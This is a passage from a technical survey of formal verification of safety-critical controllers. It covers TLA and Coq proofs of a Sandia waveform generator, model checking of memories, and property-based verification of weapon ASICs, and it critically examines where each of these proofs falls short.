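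The result also depends on how Evans translated events. The specification rules out both roads being green at once indirectly, through the order of the light changes, provided that every real change has a matching event. If he had left out a change, it would have been among the hidden events, and FDR would have ignored it. The specification also has no event for a reset, and he does not show how the check treats one that arrives during a green phase.

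### Proof inside an engineering team

Evans wrote that formal methods tend to "demand complete allegiance" from their users, which he considered unrealistic in a team drawn from several disciplines. In his project, the hardware engineers kept working as they had before, and the formal-methods staff adapted to them. With B-VHDL, by contrast, engineers had to write in B, even if it looked like VHDL.

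Starting from existing VHDL makes formal methods easier to introduce, but it gives up the kind of saving that Rolls-Royce reported from writing formal specifications at the start. A proof can then find mistakes only after someone has built on them. Williams also expected this arrangement to cost more. Evans gives no figures for staff time or errors found, and does not say whether the real controller passed.

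Evans noted that in a small team, the people who write the requirements usually also help build the system, so their requirements tend to prescribe the solution they already have in mind. He chose CSP partly because it can express such requirements directly, as sequences of steps. This is practical, but a specification that closely follows the intended design is less likely to reveal that the design was the wrong idea. The traffic light example avoids this problem because everyone knows how traffic lights should behave. An embedded controller for a weapon has no such independent standard, so someone outside the design team would have to check that the requirements are right.

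The translation is also part of the trusted base. Evans justified his CSP definitions in B but did not use a tool to prove that they match the VHDL. He knew of mathematical definitions of VHDL but thought industry could not use them directly. The proof also does not cover the synthesis tool that turns VHDL into a circuit.

Evans thought the translation could be automated, which would let engineers use the method without a deep understanding of formal methods, and reported that work on this was under way. Automation would also prevent the mistakes people make when rewriting definitions by hand, as he had done to merge the processes. But an error in the translation program would be repeated every time, and FDR would then check the wrong controller.

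## A Sandia waveform generator specified in TLA and proved in Coq

Evans's method at AWE starts from a design that hardware engineers have already written. Sandia's engineers had often worked in that order too, but by 2016 some wanted to write the formal specification first. In *Verification by Way of Refinement*, Johnson-Freyd, Hulette and Ariola (2016) describe a circuit they specified this way, the Arbitrary Waveform Generator, and the properties they proved about it.

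### Proof after the fact

Johnson-Freyd and colleagues admit that Sandia had made limited use of formal methods. Only a few years earlier, the laboratory was still looking for places to use them, in a one-year project described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Leveraging formal methods and fuzzing to verify security and reliability* (2012). When engineers did attempt a proof, the system often already existed, and the work turned out to be very difficult. In some cases they were still working on verification problems for systems that had entered service 30 years earlier. Johnson-Freyd and colleagues do not name these systems or describe the problems.

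A system can only be correct with respect to some specification, and an old system may have only a prose document and its code. Suppose a controller from the 1980s accepts a command while it is still starting up. The code doesn't show whether the designers wanted this, overlooked it, or relied on another part to prevent it. An analyst who reconstructs the specification from the code is likely to copy any mistake into it, and the proof will then succeed despite the mistake.

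Old designs are also hard to verify because their designers had no reason to keep the number of states small or the parts separate. Morris Wright and colleagues warned against arbitrary designs because verifying them is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every design. This does not strictly apply to a chip, which has finitely many states, but there are usually too many for that to help. Their 2023 list of research aims still includes techniques for building models of legacy code automatically. *The First Workshop on Software Systems across the National Laboratories*, planned for 2026, also aims to apply research to deployed systems, "moving beyond clean-slate academic examples".

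A 2016 poster by Armstrong and colleagues contrasts the usual practice of designing a device and then trying to prove it correct with developing the design and proof together by refinement. In refinement, engineers start with the simplest abstract model and add detail. The waveform generator was an early trial of this approach.

### A device that stores a pattern and plays it

The generator reads a pattern into its memory and, on command, plays it out as a timed waveform. Johnson-Freyd and colleagues describe it as a real circuit that Sandia was incorporating into silicon, in a system where a failure could cost lives. They do not name the system, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme, funded the work. The circuit is not specific to that use, and they suggest that a similar one could drive a musical alarm clock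 or an aircraft actuator.

The generator accepts three commands: write a pattern, run the stored pattern, and flush the memory. A separate wire carries a reset signal. The output lines carry the waveform, a signal that shows whether the device is ready, and status information such as error codes. Flush and reset both clear the device, but a flush arrives only when the device is ready for commands, while a reset has to work at any time.

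### The Temporal Logic of Actions

The team wrote its specification in the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA), which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised for describing systems that change over time. In TLA, a behaviour is an endless sequence of states, and a specification is a formula that is true of exactly the behaviours the designer allows. Johnson-Freyd and colleagues adapt one of Lamport's examples, a clock that shows only the hour:

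```
Init:  1 ≤ hr ≤ 12
Next:  hr' = (hr mod 12) + 1
Spec:  Init ∧ □[Next]
```

The prime in `hr'` marks the value in the next state, and □ means "always". The clock starts at some hour from 1 to 12, and each step either moves it on by an hour, with 12 followed by 1, or leaves the hour unchanged. The square brackets allow the second kind of step, which TLA users call stuttering.

If a designer adds a minute hand to a clock that shows only the hour, 59 of every 60 ticks leave the hour unchanged. The detailed clock would violate the simple clock's specification if TLA did not allow such stuttering steps. Because TLA allows them, refinement is logical implication, meaning that the detailed specification implies the simple one.

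It also suits devices that do not share a clock. *A Topos Semantics for a Higher-order Temporal Logic of Actions* (Johnson-Freyd, Aytac and Hulette, 2019) gives the example of a network that connects an engine, door locks and a security system, each running at its own speed. A logic that depends on a common "next tick" cannot describe such a network properly, because one device may take several steps while another takes none.

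### The basic model

The generator's first model has four variables. `ready` is true or false, `status` is Valid or Invalid, and `memory` and `output` each hold a pattern. The model doesn't define what a pattern is, except that one pattern is empty. At power-on, `ready` is false and the output is empty. After that, five actions can change the state.

| Action | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
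| Initialize | `ready` is false | `ready` becomes true; `status` becomes Valid or Invalid; if Valid, the memory is now empty |
| Reset | always | `ready` becomes false; the output is now empty; `status` and `memory` may take any value |
| Write(*p*) | `ready` is true and `status` is Valid | the memory holds *p*, unless *p* is the empty pattern, which changes nothing |
| Run | `ready` is true and `status` is Valid | the stored pattern moves to the output and the memory is now empty |
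| Flush | `ready` is true and `status` is Valid | memory and output are both empty |

The specification allows the memory to hold anything after a reset, so the circuit does not have to erase the old pattern at once. The old pattern still cannot play, because the device accepts no commands until Initialize has emptied the memory and produced a Valid status.

Johnson-Freyd and colleagues state several theorems about this model. One is that a command is possible exactly when the device is ready and its status is valid:

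`Spec ⇒ □(CommandsEnabled ⇔ (ready = TRUE ∧ status = Valid))`

Another, `Spec ⇒ □(ENABLED Reset)`, means that a reset is possible in every state the device can reach. Both are safety properties. The main liveness property is that the device never stays unready forever:

`Spec ⇒ (ready = FALSE ⤳ ready = TRUE)`

The wavy arrow means "leads eventually to". The table alone doesn't guarantee this, since a device that stuttered forever after power-on would obey every row. The specification therefore assumes fairness, meaning that Initialize cannot remain possible forever without happening. With that assumption the theorem follows almost at once, so most of the work is showing that the real circuit satisfies it.

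The liveness property is also weaker than it may sound. Initialize may set the status to Invalid, which leaves the device ready but rejecting every command until someone resets it. A generator that did this every time would satisfy all of these theorems without ever playing a pattern. That may be a sensible way to model a device whose memory can fail, but it means the liveness theorem does not rule out a dud, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

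### Commands that take time and patterns that play out

In the basic model, a command takes one step, and so does playing a whole pattern. Real hardware takes several steps for each, so the team wrote two more detailed models, one for commands and one for playing patterns.

The command model adds a variable `cmd`, which holds the current command, and a variable `ctrl`, which is Ready, Busy or Done. The device accepts a command and becomes Busy, carries it out and becomes Done, and then returns to Ready. The middle step corresponds to an ordinary Write, Run or Flush in the basic model. The other two are stuttering steps because they leave the memory and the output unchanged.

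The main liveness property of the command model is that a Busy device eventually becomes Ready again. This needs two more fairness assumptions, because otherwise the device could accept a command and then do nothing forever. The property can hold even if the device doesn't carry out the command, because a reset can interrupt it and the initialization that follows also sets `ctrl` to Ready.

The playback model still treats each command as a single event, but represents the memory as a sequence of elements, each of which is itself a pattern. A new variable, `mode`, is either Record or Play. One action starts playback, another moves the first element from the memory to the output, and a third ends playback once the memory is empty.

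This model is harder to relate to the basic one, because halfway through playback the pattern is partly in the memory and partly on the output, a state the basic model does not have. The team's solution was a refinement mapping, a function that turns each detailed state into a basic one. During playback, the mapping puts the elements already played back in front of the remaining ones and treats the result as the contents of the basic memory. The output counts as empty until playback ends. For a pattern of three elements, *a*, *b* and *c*, it works like this:

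| Step | Detailed memory | Detailed output | Basic memory | Basic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before playback | *a b c* | empty | *a b c* | empty |
| start playback | *a b c* | empty | *a b c* | empty |
| play *a* | *b c* | *a* | *a b c* | empty |
| play *b* | *c* | *a b* | *a b c* | empty |
| play *c* | empty | *a b c* | *a b c* | empty |
| end playback | empty | *a b c* | empty | *a b c* |

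The basic state changes only in the last row, and that change is exactly the Run action. All the other steps are stuttering steps. The mapping works only if the output is empty when playback starts, a condition missing from the paper's prose. Without it, a second playback straight after the first would match no action of the basic model.

### Why model checking was not enough

The team first used TLA+, Lamport's specification language based on TLA. The theorems passed its model checker, but only after the team had replaced the undefined set of patterns with a particular finite one. With three patterns, the four variables of the basic model have 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of values, which a computer can check instantly. If patterns were 32-bit strings, there would be 2⁶⁶ combinations, or about 70 billion billion.

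Engineers elsewhere have accepted this limitation. *TLA+ Use at Intel* reports that model checking can usually cover only a "highly restricted set of system parameters", and that engineers there regard it as a way to find bugs rather than prove their absence. The TLA+ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* describes a Microsoft team that used model checking to find a bug when a data replication service occasionally failed its tests. The team specified the intended behaviour, quickly found the fault in the design, and fixed the code.

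The remaining doubt about the waveform generator was probably small. The basic actions only copy patterns and check whether they are empty, so it is hard to see how a fault could appear with the hundredth pattern but not with the first three. But this argument is informal, and Johnson-Freyd and colleagues wanted a proof.

They also wanted a proof that someone else could check. A counterexample is easy to check by hand, but when the TLA+ model checker found no violation, it reported that result without a proof. The result was therefore only as reliable as the checker, which is a complicated program.

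### Moving to Coq

Coq, since renamed Rocq, is a proof assistant, a program for writing proofs with some automation. A small core program, the kernel, checks every finished proof, so errors in the automation cannot make Coq accept a false theorem. Other researchers had already used Coq to verify the CompCert compiler and to prove the four colour theorem.

But Coq's logic has no built-in notion of time, so the team defined TLA inside it and called the result TLACoq. A behaviour becomes a function from the natural numbers to states. "Always *P*" means that, from every point, *P* holds for the rest of the behaviour. The team also proved in Coq that if two behaviours differ only in stuttering, meaning steps that leave the state unchanged, every formula has the same truth value for both. Proofs about a device can therefore ignore those steps.

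The proof that the hour clock always shows a number from 1 to 12 illustrates the work involved. Like the dishwasher proof, it uses induction. Coq automatically proves the starting case and nearly all of the step from one hour to the next, but it needs to be given a lemma from its library, that a number mod 12 lies between 0 and 11. Adding 1 then gives a number from 1 to 12.

The generator's proofs take the same approach and leave the definition of a pattern open. They assume only that the empty pattern is a pattern, and that every pattern either equals the empty one or does not. The second assumption has to be stated because Coq's logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false. The playback model also leaves the maximum length of the memory open, provided it is greater than zero. One proof therefore covers every kind of pattern and every length of memory. The team reports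 that it proved all the properties it had stated.

Johnson-Freyd and colleagues write that their confidence now depends only on Coq's kernel and its fairly simple logic, but it also depends on their own definition of TLA. If they had defined "always" incorrectly, the kernel would be checking theorems about a different logic. The definition is short enough for an expert to read, which is an improvement on trusting a model checker.

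### Combining the two models

The command model and the playback model each add something the full device needs. In TLA+, the team had to restate almost the whole basic model in each, and did not want to write it out a fourth time.

TLA allows a designer to join two specifications with "and". But each detailed model has its own copy of `ready`, `status`, `memory` and `output`, so joining them without further constraints would produce a device with two status lines that could have different values. The team therefore allowed only pairs of detailed states that correspond to the same basic state. For example, if the playback half is in the middle of playing *a b c*, the command half must have *a b c* in its memory. The combined specification requires each half to follow its own rules under this restriction.

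Mathematicians call this construction a push-out. It is the least restrictive model that refines both halves consistently. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen had proposed push-outs for combining components more than 20 years earlier, and others had applied them to temporal logic in the early 1990s, but Johnson-Freyd and colleagues believed that nobody had used them with TLA. Coq treated the two copies of the basic model as unrelated types, so the team had to write a function to translate one into the other.

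The combination appears to have a gap, because the halves influence each other only through the basic state. In the playback table, the basic state changes only when playback ends, so that step must coincide with the one in which the command half carries out a Run command. Nothing ties the earlier steps, which put the elements on the output, to any command. As the paper describes the two models, the combined device could output the entire pattern before anyone requested it.

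None of the theorems stated in the paper rules out early playback, though the team may have done so in the Coq files, and the real circuit may well wait for the command. The proof that the playback model refines the basic one does not rule it out either, because the basic model counts the output as empty until playback ends. A condition that playback can start only when the current command is Run would rule it out, but someone would first have to notice that the condition was missing, and a valid proof of the existing theorems would not reveal that.

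### Effort and what remained unproved

Johnson-Freyd and colleagues say that the engineers found the work worthwhile, but do not report how many hours it took or how long the proofs were. Working with formal methods specialists clarified details of the original requirements document, and writing the specification raised questions that would otherwise have come up during programming or testing, when changes were harder to make. The team estimated that the time saved later justified the effort of specification and model checking. That estimate does not include the Coq proofs, and nobody built the same component without formal methods for comparison. The industrial savings that Williams reported in 1992 had also come mostly from specification.

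The team hoped to build a model checker inside Coq and perhaps prove it correct, which would have made many of the handwritten proofs unnecessary.

All the theorems concern models, and no proof connected the models to the circuit. The team acknowledged that the hardware and low-level code implementing such models were "not certified", and left that link to future work. Stuttering makes the link harder to build, because a TLA model may pause at any time, whereas a circuit does something at every tick of its clock. *A Domain-Specific Language for High-Consequence Control Software* (Armstrong and Hulette, 2019) gives every state in the hardware-like version of a model an explicit "stay here" transition for the ticks when nothing else can happen. This makes the model closer to a real circuit, but harder to refine further.

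Armstrong and Hulette used TLA inside Coq again to define Q Charts, Sandia's later statechart language. They write that they proved that refining a chart by its graphical rules also refines its behaviour, and that Coq had checked their proofs. The printed Coq code does not fully support this. The last theorem, which makes that connection, ends with `Abort`, the command that abandons an unfinished proof. Coq does not let other proofs use an abandoned theorem, but a reader has to look at the code to find out that the proof is missing.

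## Verifying a random access memory and the limits of exhaustive checking

Johnson-Freyd and colleagues turned to a proof assistant because their model checker could handle only a few patterns. Five years earlier, another Sandia project had tried to combine theorem proving with the automation of a model checker. In *Complete Formal Verification of Stateful Designs for High Consequence Systems* (2011), Kevin Hulin of the University of Texas at Dallas and Yalin Hu of Sandia applied both techniques to a random access memory (RAM), which can read or write any word directly by its address.

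Sandia National Laboratories' *More-reliable Methods of Verification for FPGA-based Digital Systems* explains that Sandia was replacing many components of critical systems with modern digital devices, often FPGAs, including in programmes that extend the life of nuclear weapons. Its engineers checked these devices mainly by simulation, although simulating every pair of inputs to a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers would take 585,000 years. A circuit with memory is harder still to check exhaustively, because its response also depends on what it has stored.

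### The memory as a state machine

Hulin and Hu's memory holds *N* words of *M* bits each. A state consists of an input value, an address, a control bit that selects read or write, an output value, and the stored words. The stored words all start at zero, and each step is a read or a write.

| Operation | Stored words | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Read, valid address | no change | the word at that address |
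| Read, invalid address | no change | 0 |
| Write, valid address | the word at that address becomes the input, cut to *M* bits | no change |
| Write, invalid address | no change | no change |

The specification has three properties. After a read, the output must equal the word at the chosen address. After a write, that address must hold the input, cut to *M* bits, and every other word must be unchanged. In every reachable state, each stored word must lie between 0 and 2ᴹ − 1. Hulin and Hu call the read and write properties liveness, but under the usual definitions they are safety properties, because each requires its result within one step.

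The printed read property compares the output with the stored word after the read has finished, so a memory that erased each word on reading it and always output zero would satisfy it. The printed write property does not rule out this fault, because it covers only writes. The model itself never erases a word this way, and Hulin and Hu also ran some specifications that they do not list, which may have covered this fault.

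### From three days to 600 bits

Hulin and Hu ran NuSMV, an open-source model checker that Morris Wright and colleagues were still using on weapon firmware in 2023, on a desktop PC with 8 gigabytes of memory. Their first version of the write property had two formulas for each combination of address and value. Ten 16-bit words have 10 × 65,536 combinations, so NuSMV had to check about 1.3 million formulas. Hulin and Hu concluded that this approach would not finish in a reasonable time beyond about 12 words. With 16-bit words, they stopped it after three days.

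They then rewrote the property to compare words bit by bit, which takes four formulas for each stored bit. Two require that a 1 stays 1 and a 0 stays 0 unless the memory writes to that word, and the other two require that writing a 1 or a 0 stores it. Ten 16-bit words need only 640 formulas. This version also rules out the memory that erases what it reads, because a bit must keep its value during reads and during writes to other words. With these formulas, NuSMV could check memories of up to about 600 bits before run times grew sharply.

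A 600-bit memory can hold 2⁶⁰⁰ different contents, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. FDR could not handle the roughly 268 million combinations in Evans's first traffic-light model because it tried to list them. NuSMV avoids listing states by using a binary decision diagram to represent a whole set of them at once, an approach that *Symbolic model checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) describes. The diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about single bits, with identical parts merged. For example, a diagram with one question can represent all 2⁵⁹⁹ states whose first bit is 0.

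The order of the questions can greatly affect the size of the diagram. To express the rule that a 16-bit word does not change, the diagram has to compare 16 old bits with 16 new ones. If each old bit comes just before its new counterpart, about 50 questions are enough. If all the old bits come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for each of the 65,536 possible old words, and nearly 200,000 questions in total. Hulin and Hu got their best results with NuSMV's option to reorder the bits automatically.

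They also point out that the memory's transitions are sparse, which makes compact diagrams easy to build. One write changes at most one word, so a memory of 38 16-bit words can move from any state to only about 2.5 million of its 2⁶⁰⁸ possible states.

Sparse transitions do not always make exhaustive checking feasible. Hu reports in *Exploring Formal Verification Methodology for FPGA-based Digital Systems* that an implementation of the encryption standard AES was too complex to model efficiently in NuSMV. AES encrypts 128 bits at a time with a key of at most 256 bits, for a total of at most 384, and once the block and key are loaded, each step has only one possible successor. Hu says only that AES is computationally intensive. The likely reason is that encryption makes every output bit depend on every input bit, which leaves few identical parts for a decision diagram to merge.

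### Splitting the memory

Six hundred bits is only 75 bytes, and Hulin and Hu acknowledge that most modern digital systems have more than 100 bytes of RAM. They thought a theorem prover could easily verify a memory of any size, but they wanted a method that could run without human help. So they used the theorem prover ACL2 to justify dividing a memory into parts, and checked the parts with NuSMV.

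Suppose an engineer splits an eight-word memory in half. The first half holds addresses 0 to 3 and the second holds addresses 4 to 7. The second half subtracts 4 from each address, so a read from address 6 becomes a read from address 2 of that half. Hulin and Hu proved that each half is itself a memory, that joining the halves restores the original, and that reading from or writing to the halves has the same effect as reading from or writing to the whole.

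The main theorem is that if both parts of a memory satisfy the read, write and range properties, the whole memory does too. The read property carries over because every valid address belongs to exactly one part, and that part satisfies the property and gives the same output as the whole would. The same theorem applies to each part, so an engineer can keep splitting the memory until every part is a single word.

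*Maintaining Soundness in Hybrid Verification Approaches for Stateful Models*, a later poster by Hulin and Hu, gives the size of the original problem as 2ᴺᴹ. (The 2011 paper gives *N* × 2ᴹ, which does not match the number of states.) Splitting replaces the original problem with *N* problems of size 2ᴹ. For 38 words of 16 bits, the original problem has about 10¹⁸³ states, while the split problems have 38 × 65,536, or about 2.5 million, in total. Each extra word multiplies the original count by 65,536 but adds only 65,536 to the split total.

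The measured time, including the time to check the ACL2 proof, grew roughly linearly with the number of words. The measurements stop at around 40 words, but Hulin and Hu expected the trend to continue far beyond that, and the theorem has no size limit.

The example is too easy to show how useful the method would be. Hulin and Hu had already proved in ACL2 that reads and writes work correctly in a memory of any size, so the NuSMV runs added little. The single-word parts are also identical, so one run would have covered them all. The method would matter more for a circuit whose parts are hard to reason about but small enough to check automatically. Someone would still have to find the right way to divide the circuit, and Hulin and Hu only hoped to automate that step later.

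### What splitting can miss

The theorem applies only to a memory that behaves like the model. A physical RAM has a decoder, a circuit that selects the word for each address. Suppose the decoder of the eight-word memory ignores the highest bit of the address, so that a write to address 6 lands in word 2. That bit only selects between the two halves, so each half still works on its own, and checking them separately would never reveal the fault.

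The theorem is still true but does not cover this circuit. To use it, an engineer would have to show that the circuit behaves like two memories joined together. Hulin and Hu modelled a generic memory and do not report such a check for any particular design. Sandia National Laboratories' *Leveraging Formal Methods and Confronting Complexity for Digital System Reliability and Security* (2011) warns more generally that verifying components does not usually verify the whole system.

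Fifteen years earlier, Pandey, Raimi and colleagues had verified much larger memories directly from their transistor-level designs (*Formal verification of PowerPC arrays using symbolic trajectory evaluation*, 1996). One was the part of a processor's cache that records which data the cache holds. It has 128 rows of 94 bits, or 12,032 bits, about 20 times NuSMV's limit in the Sandia study. Checking the hardest property took about 10 minutes on a workstation of the time.

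Their technique simulates a circuit with symbols instead of particular values. To check a read, the simulation starts with the value *u* in row *i* and marks every other row as unknown. It then reads row *j* and checks that the output is *u* whenever *i* equals *j*. Because the symbols can stand for any values, one simulation covers every row. The symbol *i* needs only 7 bits for 128 rows, and doubling the rows adds one bit.

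These simulations include the decoder. One property requires that a write to one row leave the others unchanged, which a decoder like the faulty one above would violate. Pandey and colleagues also found a real bug, in which one kind of write failed to update the record of which entries the processor had used least recently. The bug would only slow the processor down, so ordinary simulation could easily have missed it.

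The technique cannot express that something eventually happens, and it does not work out which states the circuit can reach. The second limitation hardly matters for a memory, which can normally hold any pattern of bits. If some patterns cannot occur, engineers have to specify that restriction by hand.

### What a finite state space buys

A search through a chip's finite set of states must end, but how long it takes depends on the chip.

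| Device | Bits of state | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 3 | 8 |
| Evans's traffic lights (phase and two counts) | 13 | 8,192 |
| Largest memory Hulin and Hu checked whole | about 600 | about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |
| PowerPC cache record | 12,032 | about 10³⁶²² |
| Processor with 1 megabyte of on-chip memory | about 8.4 million | a number with about 2.5 million digits |

A program that examined a billion states per second would check every state of the traffic lights in about 8 microseconds and every state of the 600-bit memory in about 10¹⁶⁴ years. Exhaustive checking is therefore practical for a small controller. Anything much larger still has a finite number of states, so an answer exists, but engineers need another way to find it.

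The table, however, is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. Engineers verified the cache record, but NuSMV failed to verify AES, which has far less data. In the talk *Model Checking*, Clarke, one of the technique's inventors, describes state explosion as inevitable in the worst case but reports considerable progress on kinds of system that are common in practice. For neural networks, the number of on/off patterns of the ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) likewise does not determine how hard a proof will be.

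A memory is also easier to verify than a controller of the same size because its properties concern a single step. They can be checked without considering how the memory came to hold its contents, whereas the dishwasher proof needed a stronger property than the original requirement. Control logic has many requirements that depend on earlier events. For example, nothing may arm before a prearm signal. So a method that can check a 600-bit memory may well fail on a 600-bit controller.

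Some newer model checkers look for the stronger property automatically. The IC3 algorithm builds it piece by piece from states that would break the proof, which often avoids exploring the whole state space. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) reports that rIC3, a tool based on IC3, won the bit-level safety tracks of the 2024 and 2025 hardware model checking competitions. Memories are still awkward to check. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025) lists problems that treat a memory as an array of words, instead of as separate bits, among those the tool did not yet support.

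Engineers verify large processors in pieces. Centaur Technology's *Centaur Verification Approach* (2010) describes work on a chip with 97.5 million transistors. Engineers proved a separate theorem for each instruction they verified in the units that carry out calculations, using decision diagrams, case splitting and the ACL2 theorem prover. This works because a processor's instructions already divide its behaviour into separately defined pieces. Morris Wright and colleagues want formal guidelines that would help teams design weapon components that engineers can verify.

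## Proving requirements on weapon chips with commercial tools

In October 2014, three years after Hulin and Hu checked their generic memory, Sandia's chip factory began making wafers for a large production run of ASICs, as Sandia Lab News (2015) reported. The chips were for the B61-12 bomb, the W88 submarine missile warhead, and a new fuze for the W87, a warhead for land-based missiles. The last B61-12 and W88 units have since left production, according to Seapower's *As W88 Warhead Production Ends, Sandia Looks to Next Phase*.

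### Why the new parts are digital

Life-extension programmes replace ageing parts to keep old weapons in service. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) gives cost as a reason for making the new parts digital, in addition to the reasons Epifanovskaya gave.

FPGAs and ASICs have different weaknesses. An FPGA is manufactured without the customer's design, which Sandia National Laboratories counts as a security advantage. But engineers have to configure it with the vendor's software, which may introduce vulnerabilities that simulation would miss. Radiation is a problem for any chip from a commercial production line. Sandia's *Radiation Protection for Stockpile Microelectronics* describes materials and processes the lab developed to build protection into the chip itself.

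It is hard to tell how much logic the weapons now contain. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) told GAO, the auditing agency of the U.S. Congress, that current weapons generally have little information technology at risk because of their age, and that those due after 2030 may have more. This seems at odds with the custom chips from three programmes, but the officials may not have counted a chip with fixed logic as information technology. GAO noted that NNSA was still working towards a formal definition of information technology for weapons.

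### The digital assurance campaign

Sandia's white paper describes Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems, a seven-year, $45 million research campaign. The campaign covers controllers in nuclear weapons, hypersonic vehicles, satellites, and individual pieces of infrastructure such as nuclear power generators. Sandia considers its current methods for assessing digital parts ad hoc, slow and costly. It wants methods that are at least a hundred times faster or cheaper, or that can handle technology a hundred times more complex.

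The campaign's test team will build assurance cases under three sets of conditions. These cases link claims to evidence, much as Herrmann and Peercy's reliability cases did. In the first, the team has two weeks to reassess a controller after a surprise such as a failed test. In the second, it has six months to build a new controller by altering the requirements of an old one. In the third, it will try to build an entirely secure controller at any cost, though Sandia assumes this is impossible. The public test device is SIDLOC, a satellite identification and location unit that flew on an Ariane 6 rocket in July 2024.

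The research concentrates on cases where a controller fails to function, violating the "always" half of the always/never requirements. Most of Sandia's earlier proofs concerned the "never" half. The campaign also considers an adversary with the resources of a state and one insider. The insider may be a person or something like a corrupted compiler, which a proof about source code would not detect.

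Sandia National Laboratories' *Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign FY26 Call* (2024) emphasizes four problems for projects in fiscal 2026: modelling adversaries and hazards, tracing the consequences of failures, showing that hardware contains nothing unexpected, and combining evidence from different techniques. Reliability cases in the 1990s had left the last problem unsolved. Little has appeared since the call, and Sandia's public pages in 2026 still describe aims and refer readers to the 2024 white paper. On the campaign's home page, however, Sandia now promises the hundredfold improvement only "when a baseline exists". No public document appears to report how a controller performed under any of the three sets of conditions.

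### Assertions about a chip design

Sandia had been assessing commercial and open-source verification tools for some years before the campaign, as its *Survey of Existing Tools for Formal Verification* (2014) describes. *Formal Verification of Digial ASICs* (Michnovicz, 2016) describes how Sandia's chip engineers were using two commercial model checkers, JasperGold and OneSpin DV-Verify.

Both tools work on the register-transfer level (RTL) design, the hardware code that specifies what each register in the chip holds after each tick of the clock. The engineer adds assertions, which are short formal statements about the signals in that code. Two assertions for the dishwasher could look like this:

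```
pump_on |-> door_closed
start && door_closed && !lock_on |=> lock_on
```

The first requires the door to be closed on every tick when the pump is on. The second requires that if someone presses start while the door is closed and the lock is off, the lock is on at the next tick. The part before the arrow is the antecedent, and the part after it is the consequent. For each assertion, the tool tries to prove that no sequence of inputs can violate it.

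Evans at AWE had to translate VHDL into CSP by hand before he could check it. Commercial tools read the hardware code directly, which removes that translation from the trusted base but adds a large program whose internals the customer cannot inspect. Neither Evans's proof nor the commercial tools' proofs cover the synthesis tool, which turns the RTL design into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them.

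Michnovicz calls formal verification a success at Sandia. The engineers proved critical requirements and, after traditional verification was finished, found corner cases that led to bug fixes. This is the clearest public evidence that formal methods caught faults in Sandia chips that testing had missed. But he names no chips or requirements and does not give the number or severity of the bugs. The same engineers may have worked on the ASICs for the three weapons, but this is not clear from his slides.

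In the same year, Armstrong and colleagues argued that weapon controls needed more assurance than commercial tools could offer, even though the devices were often simpler than commercial ones. Michnovicz's complaints partly support this argument. He found requirements that were often incomplete or too imprecise to express formally. Some referred to things that don't exist inside the chip, just as a requirement that a dishwasher must not scald its owner would. When the engineers could not prove a requirement as written, they sometimes proved what the designer had intended.

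The tools also could not prove system-level requirements directly. Engineers had to split each one by hand into a large set of properties about individual registers, labeled p1 to p50 in Michnovicz's diagram. Unlike Hulin and Hu, who had a theorem to justify splitting their memory into parts, they could only argue informally that the low-level properties implied the requirement. Michnovicz complained that the documentation became an unwieldy "proof by intimidation".

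### A temperature display

His example is a chip that reads several sensors, including a thermometer, and receives commands one bit at a time over a serial bus. The chip displays the current temperature until a "stop temperature display" command freezes the display. The requirement is that no other command may affect the temperature subsystem.

The assertion language cannot express the requirement's "shall not affect" because an assertion describes one run of the chip at a time, and this phrase compares two. If the sensor readings are the same in both runs and only the commands differ, the display should be the same. "Temperature subsystem" is also a problem because it assumes that the chip has a separate part with that name, and a designer may have spread the work over several parts.

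Michnovicz therefore replaced the requirement with another. If the stop command has not arrived, the output to the display must depend only on the readings from the temperature sensor. The chip calculates that output with a nontrivial algorithm, so the engineer has to prove the calculation step by step. Suppose that the algorithm averages eight readings. The properties might be:

1. When a reading arrives, the chip adds it to a running sum.
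2. After the eighth reading, the chip stores one eighth of the sum as the average and resets the sum to zero.
3. The display shows the stored average in degrees.

A faulty chip can satisfy all three properties, even though they seem to cover the calculation. Suppose an unrelated command overwrites the sum between the third and fourth readings. The chip still adds the fourth reading, divides by eight, and displays the result, so every property holds, but the command has changed the displayed temperature. The list also needs a property requiring the sum to stay the same on any tick without a reading, and a similar one for the stored average. In a list of 50 properties, a missing one would be easy to overlook.

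The engineer also has to define the stop command as a family of signal patterns on the command wires. If the definition leaves out a valid form of the command, the chip violates the property when it freezes its display in response to that form, so the proof fails and someone investigates. If the definition includes another command, the property no longer applies once that command arrives, so the proof passes even if that command wrongly freezes the display.

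Michnovicz's version also drops part of the original requirement. It covers only runs in which no stop command has arrived, so a chip that unfreezes its display on receiving some unrelated command would satisfy it but violate the original.

An engineer could avoid some of these problems by giving the tool two copies of the chip and requiring their displays to match when they receive the same sensor readings but different commands, none of them the stop command. This would express "shall not affect" directly, without describing the averaging, but it would double the number of bits in the state. Michnovicz's suggested remedies are more precise requirements, tools that support more abstract descriptions and formal reasoning about how properties combine, and designs created by refinement, the approach that Johnson-Freyd and colleagues were trying that year.

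### Checking for gaps between properties

Four years later, *Ensuring completeness of formal verification with Gap Free Verification* (Punnoose, 2020) described Sandia's use of a OneSpin feature that automatically looks for missing properties. Punnoose had noticed that engineers usually write requirements to describe what a device does, which suits simulation, and sometimes overlook the "shall not" requirements that formal methods handle well. Even with good requirements, a property's antecedent can be too narrow to cover every input, or its consequent loose enough to allow wrong outputs.

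OneSpin's tool, GapFree Verification, checks the set of properties for completeness, which means that the properties examine every possible input sequence and fix every output at all times. Each property covers one operation of the device and has a marked start and end, so that the next property can take over where it stops. The main checks, applied to the temperature display, would work like this:

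| Check | What it requires | A gap it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | A property fixes the outputs and visible state after a reset | The display could show anything at power-on |
| Case split and successor | Whatever inputs arrive after one property ends, another property applies | No property covers a tick without a reading |
| Determination | Each property gives every output a unique value | A property covers that tick, but the next display value depends on a sum that nothing fixes |

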